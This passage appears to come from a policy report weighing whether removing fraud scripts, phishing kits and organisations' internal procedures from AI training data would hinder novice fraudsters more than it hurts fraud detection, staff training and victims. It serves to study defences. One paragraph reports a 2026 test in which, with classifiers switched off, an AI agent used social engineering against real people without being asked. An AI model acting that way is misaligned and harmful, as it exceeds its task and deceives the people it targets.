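A developer could try to remove fraud scripts, technical kits or the internal procedures of particular organisations. No experiment has measured how any of these removals would affect what a novice can do, so the table's entries are judgements.

| Material | What a novice would lose | Where a novice could get it instead | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
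| Fraud scripts | A ready-made pretext and order of steps | News reports and public warnings | Banks, trainers, victims |
| Technical kits | Help with false sites, delivery and disguised numbers | Criminal sellers | Security staff, some web developers |
| Internal procedures | Convincing details about one organisation | Staff pages, stolen mailboxes | The organisation itself |

**Fraud scripts** and playbooks let people with no experience start work quickly in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied. This is better evidence for removing such knowledge than anything in the threat reports on influence operations, where most of the operators were already competent. But the workers got their scripts from their managers. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They routinely used it to polish drafts, translate and suggest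 replies to a victim's messages, all of which a model with no knowledge of fraud could do.

A novice working alone would lose more, because the model could no longer recall a scheme to suggest, though it might still work one out. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) had models play both scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations and found that they followed established patterns of social engineering. The models had presumably read about fraud in training, so the study does not show whether they could have invented these patterns without it.

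Technical kits look more like laboratory protocols, and they affect whether a fraud succeeds. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* reports ten phone experiments on 3,000 people at a university, in which a false caller ID significantly affected whether people revealed their Social Security numbers. Heiding and colleagues had to keep adapting the spam for their 2024 control group because email services blocked it, which suggests that delivery can be an obstacle for a beginner.

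But someone who can't build a kit can often buy one. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of an investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200. Individually written emails may also need little technical help to get delivered. Czybik and colleagues tested their emails on the university's commercial spam filter, which flagged one out of 3,949.

### Whether cybersecurity filtering already covers the kits

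A developer who filters out hacking knowledge for other reasons might also remove some of this material. But the best evidence on filtering comes from other subjects, such as biology, which O'Brien and colleagues removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) mention cyber misuse as a reason to keep knowledge out of open models, but they tested their method on medicine. They trained models on filtered text and, between ordinary training steps, raised the models' error on medical text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining to recover as one trained with filtering alone.

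The same method might work on software exploits or the code in phishing kits. It would be harder to apply to false login pages, which take much the same programming as real ones. Knowledge of delivery has a similar overlap, because an administrator who wants to stop forged email needs to understand how people forge it. A cybersecurity filter based on code and technical terms would not delete the message about the dentist's appointment.

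Companies also protect against cyber misuse with classifiers, which screen what a deployed model does but don't remove its knowledge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 cybersecurity test in which such classifiers were switched off and an AI agent used social engineering against real people without being asked to. As with influence operations, filtering the training data might hinder such an agent more than a human fraudster, but probably not if the agent could search the web.

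### An organisation's own rules

Internal procedures come closest to passing all four tests of separability. A company's rules on who may approve a payment, or what its help desk asks before resetting a password, appear in few documents. A model cannot derive them from general knowledge, the public would not miss them, and further training on other text would not restore them. Participants in Francia and colleagues' study judged emails partly by whether they fitted normal practice at work, so knowing these procedures would help an attacker.

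Most such rules should never have entered a public model's training data. They are more likely to be in a model that a company has fine-tuned on its own documents, where employees need them. The company would do better to control who can use that model, or keep the documents in a separate database that checks permissions. Filtering internal documents out of public models is still worthwhile, but it protects only against attackers who have not already found the rules elsewhere.

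### What fraud detection would lose

Removing fraud scripts would also remove much of what people write to prevent fraud. An advice page from CMS, the agency that runs the American Medicare programme, describes a real scam call. A polite woman told the writer's mother-in-law that a new Medicare card was in the mail, then asked her to confirm her number and address. A filter for fraud scripts would probably delete this page because it explains step by step how the fraud worked. Such warnings are probably far more common on the open web than criminals' own manuals.

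Models are already useful for detecting phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Because the legitimate sample was so small, the model's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The model also had the sender's address, and most of the phishing emails came from the researchers' own tool. The same paper describes PhishLLM, a detector that uses a model's knowledge of which web addresses belong to which brands. An overbroad filter for technical kits might remove some of this knowledge.

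Frauds are much harder to detect when they sound friendly. Gressel and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, on simulated conversations. It flagged 98% of tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands, but correctly identified none of the romance-baiting conversations. The romance-baiting conversations stopped before anyone mentioned money, so a filter would have had to recognise the pattern of the whole relationship, which takes more knowledge of how such frauds develop.

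Newer detectors try to supply it. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested a system that listens to a simulated scam call and warns the user what the caller is likely to try next. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) had language models label the tactics in Chinese scam calls, using a list given in the prompt. The labels agreed reasonably well with those of two human annotators. This suggests that a bank could restore some of a filtered model's missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt, as a criminal could, though the models tested had not been filtered.

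Removing knowledge of specific frauds from a model could hurt victims more than it hinders criminals. A criminal knows which fraud he is committing and can describe it in the prompt. A pensioner who asks a chatbot whether the man on the phone is really from her bank can't supply the fraud's script, because she doesn't know it.

Removing this knowledge would also make staff training harder. Czybik and colleagues recommend that training include personalised phishing, although the evidence on how well such training works is mixed. A model that could not write a convincing phishing email would be little help in preparing the practice emails. A model also needs to know how a fraud works to explain it to potential victims. In Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, the strongest warning was associated with a disclosure rate less than half that without a warning.

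Other defences don't depend on limiting what a model knows. Heiding and Lermen argue that cryptographic proof of a message's sender protects people more reliably than judging its content, since malicious and legitimate messages can be identical. Such proof would help the dentist's patient, whose two emails differ only in who sent them and where the link leads. Banks can also intervene later. A retired doctor aged 85, who clicked a link in Heiding and Lermen's study, said he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.
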